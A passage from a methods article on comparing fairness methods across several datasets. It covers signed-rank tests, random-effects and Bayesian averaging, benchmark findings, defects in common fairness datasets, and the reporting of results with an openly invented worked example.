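The starting gaps differ just as much. A method that closed every gap would gain 16.7 points on Adult and 0.2 on ACSMobility, so the average would depend mostly on the datasets with the largest initial gaps. Noise also differs, with the gap varying six times as much between runs on German Credit as on Adult. Taufiq and colleagues argue against setting one fairness limit for all of them, because the achievable trade-off between accuracy and fairness differs by dataset.

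Han and colleagues put their datasets on one scale by dividing each result by that of ordinary training. This works for Adult but not where the gap under ordinary training is close to zero. On ACSMobility, a change from 0.2 to 0.4 points would count as doubling unfairness. They recommend against testing fairness methods on datasets where the gap is very small or unstable. A researcher who follows this advice should exclude such datasets before seeing how the new method performs on them. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) did this for a different prediction task, applying written rules to 105 candidate tasks and fixing the resulting list of 21 datasets before training any fairness method.

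### Five datasets, four summaries

Suppose a researcher tests a smoothing method on five datasets and measures the reduction in the equal-opportunity gap on each, as a paired difference with a corrected standard error. A positive difference means the gap narrowed. The numbers are invented.

| Dataset | People behind the smallest rate | Gain, in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
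| A | 20,000 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| B | 5,000 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 to 4.0 |
| C | 600 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| D | 120 | −4.5 | 3.0 | −10.4 to 1.4 |
| E | 40 | 10.0 | 6.0 | −1.8 to 21.8 |

The average gain across the five datasets is 2.0 points, but it comes entirely from dataset E because the gains on A to D add up to zero. E's estimate is also the least precise and accounts for 78% of the variance of the average. The 95% interval for the average runs from −0.7 to 4.7, so the method looks unproven even though it clearly narrowed the gap on A and B.

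**Win–tie–loss counts.** By sign alone, the method has four wins and one loss. If every interval that includes zero counts as a tie, it has two wins, three ties and no losses. Neither count reflects the size of the gains, and the second treats D and E as ties when the method's effect on them is unknown. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, advises against counting only the significant results, because a significance test cannot tell which differences are due to chance. Four wins out of five is also weak evidence, since a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time if the method had no effect.

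Demšar recommends the signed-rank test for comparing two classifiers over several datasets. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. Here the order from smallest to largest is C, A, B, D, E. Only D, which ranks fourth, is negative, so the sum is 4. If the method had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Seven of them have a sum of 4 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 7/32, or 0.44.

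With five datasets, the test cannot give a significant result at the 0.05 level, even if the method wins on all five. Only one of the 32 possible sign patterns has no negative differences, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With six datasets it is 2/64, or 0.031, but the method has to win on all six. The test also ignores the standard errors, so D and E get the highest ranks for having the largest differences, even though they are the two noisiest datasets.

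**A random-effects average.** This method, common in medical meta-analysis, treats the observed gain $y_i$ on dataset $i$ as the sum of three parts:

$$y_i=\mu+u_i+e_i.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average true gain over all datasets of this kind, $u_i$ is the difference between the true gain on dataset $i$ and that average, and $e_i$ is the measurement error. The standard deviation of $u_i$, written $\tau$, measures how much the true gain varies between datasets. Each dataset gets a weight of $1/(s_i^2+\tau^2)$, where $s_i$ is its standard error. When $\tau$ is zero, the most precise dataset dominates the estimate of $\mu$, but as $\tau$ grows very large, the weights become nearly equal.

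In the example, the usual estimate of $\tau$ is 1.4 points. The average gain is 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 3.0. This interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats $\tau$ as known, even though five datasets give only a rough estimate of it.

The spread also gives a forecast for the next dataset. Its true gain should lie within

$$\mu\pm3.18\sqrt{\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}^2},$$

where SE is the standard error of the average, here 0.84, and the multiplier 3.18 allows for having only five datasets. The forecast runs from −3.8 to 6.5 points. Someone who wants to use the method on a sixth dataset therefore can't rule out that it would widen the gap there. The interval for the average does not answer this question. With hundreds of datasets it would become very narrow, while the forecast would stay about as wide as the true variation between datasets.

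*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017) turns the same structure into a hierarchical Bayesian model. The model starts from the differences in individual runs, accounts for the overlap between splits, and estimates both the gain on each dataset and the distribution those gains come from. It then gives the probability that the difference on a new dataset will be positive, negative or too small to matter.

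A simplified version needs only the gains and standard errors in the table. The results below assume that any average gain is equally plausible beforehand and that $\tau$ is probably below 4 points (a half-normal prior with scale 2).

| Dataset | Observed gain | Weight in the plain average | Weight in the random-effects average | Gain estimated by the Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 20% | 35% | 1.0 |
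| B | 3.0 | 20% | 32% | 2.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 20% | 24% | 0.8 |
| D | −4.5 | 20% | 6% | −0.1 |
| E | 10.0 | 20% | 2% | 2.1 |

The model hardly changes the precise results for A and B, but it moves the noisy ones for D and E most of the way towards the average. A 10-point gain measured on 40 people is more likely to be a modest gain plus luck than a real 10-point gain.

If changes under 1 point are too small to matter, the next dataset has roughly a 60% chance of a real gain, a 10% chance of a real loss and a 30% chance of neither. These probabilities depend on the prior, because five datasets are too few to estimate $\tau$ precisely. A prior that allowed more variation between datasets would make a loss more likely.

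### How consistent fairness methods are

Large comparisons of fairness methods find that the true effect varies a lot between datasets. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* tested 17 methods on eight tasks and found a statistically significant improvement in fairness in 46% of cases on average, and a significant loss of accuracy in 66%. Both figures come from treating results on 50 overlapping splits as independent, so they are less certain than they look.

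The study then identified the method with the best trade-off for each combination of task, model, fairness measure and performance measure. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training records and then tunes the model for accuracy and fairness together, won overall but came first, alone or tied, in only 30% of cases. Another method, which alters the features and labels of the training data, was best in 77% of cases on COMPAS by sex and in none on Adult or German Credit. A third was best in 57% of cases on the bank marketing data but in only 7% overall.

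The fairness measure mattered as much as the dataset. The methods significantly narrowed the demographic-parity gap in 59% of cases but the error-rate gap in only 24%. One method had an average rank of 2 out of 17 for demographic parity and 15 for error rates. Results also varied by type of model. With logistic regression, 39% of results had a good trade-off, meaning that they lost some accuracy but beat random replacement, compared with 27% with random forests.

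FFB covers 45,079 runs of methods that change the training process. A method that penalises statistical dependence between predictions and the protected attribute had the best overall trade-off, but it did relatively worse on images than on tabular data. Adversarial debiasing gave scattered results with no clear trade-off.

Defrance and colleagues found that how well a method performs can depend on whether the model outputs decisions or scores. On ACSPublicCoverage with two groups, using a separate cut-off for each group achieved demographic parity in yes-or-no decisions with almost no loss of accuracy. On scores, the same method did badly, with an area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one) of 69.5%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training. A smoothed model should be compared on scores if its user acts on the probabilities,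 and on decisions if it has a cut-off.

The results also depended on how the groups were defined. Defrance and colleagues measured how far each group's average score was from the overall average, as a percentage of the overall average. For the same ordinary model, the largest deviation was 5% with two groups, 17% when they checked sex, age and race separately, and 48% when they checked combinations of the three.

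The broadest comparison is by Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*. They paired 44 tabular datasets with different protected attributes to get 136 scenarios, then ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on each, with five seeds and splits, for a total of 5,440 models. In many cases, a method changed the measures by no more than one point. The ranking of the methods varied considerably between scenarios, and none was consistently best.

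The choice of datasets alone could change the conclusion. Each of the seven methods had the smallest equalized-odds gap on at least one dataset in the full collection, but only four had the smallest gap on any of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. A researcher who used just those three datasets might have concluded that the other methods were never worth using. Simson and colleagues also trained models to predict each method's performance from a dataset's properties. For every method, one useful predictor of the equalized-odds gap was how easily the protected attribute could be inferred from the other features.

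None of these four comparisons included randomised smoothing or adversarial training on perturbed inputs. Three tested adversarial debiasing, which does not perturb inputs. Evidence on whether perturbation methods work consistently across datasets therefore comes from papers that tested a few datasets each.

Yurochkin and Sun's method, SenSeI, penalises changes in output between similar people. They tested it on three datasets about people, and Jung and colleagues tested it on two more, both collections of face photos.

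| Dataset | Change in accuracy, in points | Reduction in group gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | −6.1 | 13.6 |
| Occupation from biographies | +0.1 | 3.4 |
| Toxic comments | −1.6 | 0.9 |
| CelebA | −0.2 | −5.2 |
| LFW | −3.1 | −1.6 |

The group gap shrinks by an average of 2.2 points, but without Adult it widens by an average of 0.6. The signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.81. These summaries are doubtful because the studies measured the group gap in four different ways, and accuracy is balanced accuracy in the first three rows and plain accuracy in the last two. Jung and colleagues also chose their settings to minimise the difference between a photo and its edited copy rather than the group gap. The results are consistent with a method that helps on some datasets and does nothing or harm on others, but they are too few and too mixed to estimate how often.

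Missing results can bias such a collection. Jung and colleagues also tested LASSI, the method of Peychev and colleagues that smooths a learned representation. On CelebA, it narrowed the group gap from 47.1 to 31.8 points and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. They could not run it on LFW, which has too few photos to train the generative model that LASSI needs. An average over the datasets where a method runs leaves out the datasets where it can't, so a results table should list those as failures.

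### The usual datasets as a sample

The signed-rank test, the random-effects average and the Bayesian model all treat the datasets as a random sample of the situations where people might use the method. The usual fairness datasets are a poor sample, since there are few of them and researchers mostly choose them because earlier papers did. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) still relies on Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset, and pairs each with two protected attributes to get six tasks. Winning all six would give a signed-rank p-value below 0.05, but each pair of tasks uses the same people, so the effective number of datasets is closer to three.

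Larger collections overlap as well. Of the 44 entries collected by Simson and colleagues, ten are versions of the five American Community Survey (ACS) tasks, four are versions of the German Credit data and three are versions of COMPAS. The 44 come from about 22 sources, three of them synthetic. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) averages its results over 120 tasks, all from the 2018 ACS. Such an average can be very precise for that survey, but it doesn't show how a method would do on loans or court records. A researcher can allow for overlap by first averaging the results within each source and then treating the sources as the units of analysis.

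Adult and German Credit are more than 30 years old, and nearly 60% of the datasets in the Simson collection are from the United States.

Some of the data are wrong or badly suited to the purpose. Simson and colleagues summarise the known defects as contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes. Each of the three most popular datasets has a study of its problems:

- **Adult.** Ding and colleagues showed that the $50,000 threshold affects both the size of the measured gaps and the apparent benefit of fairness methods. Few women in the data earn more than that, so the task is about predicting unusually high incomes for women and fairly common ones for men.
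- **COMPAS.** Bao and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that datasets from criminal risk assessment contain many measurement errors and biases, and that a fairness gain on such data supports only limited claims about what would happen in court.
- **German Credit.** Grömping (2019) found serious errors in the published coding of the variables and released a corrected version. One category of the variable for marital status and sex combines single men with women who are or have been married, so nobody can calculate a gap by sex from these data.

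Papers also use different versions of the same dataset. Han and colleagues found that the accuracies reported in earlier papers differed by up to 17 points on Adult and 9 on German Credit. A meta-analysis of published results should therefore use only the differences between methods within each paper.

Simson and colleagues offer small collections of datasets, chosen so that the fairness methods behave as differently as possible from one dataset to the next. These collections help find where a method fails. But they exaggerate the normal variation between datasets, so a value of $\tau$ estimated from them would be too large for typical datasets.

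### A results table for a perturbation method

A good table has one row for each combination of dataset and protected attribute, sorted from most to fewest people used to calculate the smallest rate. This order puts the most informative rows first and shows why the others are uncertain. The example continues with the invented results for datasets A to E, where the researcher has set a 1-point margin for accuracy loss.

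| Dataset | People behind the smallest rate | Equal-opportunity gap, ordinary → smoothed | Gain, with 95% interval | True-positive rate, better-off group | True-positive rate, worse-off group | Accuracy loss, with upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 9.0 → 8.0 | 1.0 (0.4 to 1.6) | 80.0 → 80.0 | 71.0 → 72.0 | 0.3 (0.4) |
| B | 5,000 | 12.0 → 9.0 | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.0) | 70.0 → 69.0 | 58.0 → 60.0 | 0.5 (0.7) |
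| C | 600 | 8.0 → 7.5 | 0.5 (−1.5 to 2.5) | 65.0 → 64.0 | 57.0 → 56.5 | 0.4 (1.2) |
| D | 120 | 6.0 → 10.5 | −4.5 (−10.4 to 1.4) | 72.0 → 72.0 | 66.0 → 61.5 | 0.8 (2.5) |
| E | 40 | 16.0 → 6.0 | 10.0 (−1.8 to 21.8) | 84.0 → 80.0 | 68.0 → 74.0 | 1.0 (4.0) |

The columns for the two groups show that on A, the whole improvement came from treating the worse-off group better. On C, both groups did worse, and the gap narrowed only because the better-off group lost more. The accuracy column shows that the loss is demonstrably small only on A and B, where its upper limit is below 1 point.

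The same table needs a second set of rows for group-specific thresholds, or whichever simple baseline the researcher chose, at the same accuracy as the smoothed model. A note under the table should also give:

- the noise level or perturbation limit, and how the researcher chose it on each dataset
- whether the results are for clean or attacked data, and for a smoothed model, whether they use a cut-off or the probabilities
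- the similarity metric, and a separate measure of individual fairness if the paper claims any
- the number of splits and seeds, and the correction for overlap
- the version of each dataset, with the number of records after cleaning
- the number of settings tried for each method, including ordinary training.

The last item matters because tuning alone can change a gap by more than many fairness methods do. In *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS*, Das and Dooley (2023) tried 100 random combinations of settings for each of three kinds of neural network on Adult, COMPAS and ACSIncome, with no fairness method, and averaged each result over six seeds. The demographic-parity gap had a standard deviation of more than 5 points across the settings, and some moved it by up to 40 points.

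A suitable summary of the table would be "Smoothing narrowed the equal-opportunity gap by 1.0 points on A (95% interval 0.4 to 1.6) and 3.0 points on B (2.0 to 4.0), and lost less than 1 point of accuracy on both. The results on C, D and E are inconclusive, because their intervals include both gains and losses." If the paper also makes a claim about new datasets, it should add the random-effects model's forecast of −3.8 to 6.5 points.

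Three tempting summaries would be wrong. The average in "Smoothing narrowed the gap by 2 points on average" depends on dataset E. "Smoothing improved fairness on four of five datasets" holds only if the results on C and E count as successes. "Smoothing has no effect on small datasets" does not follow from a lack of evidence for an effect.

The results also don't show that the method works better on large datasets, because the intervals for all three small ones include the 1-point gain seen on A. The researcher could test this by training on random samples of 1,000 records from A and measuring the gap on A's full test set. That test set is large enough to measure the gap precisely, so any change in the gain would come from having less training data.
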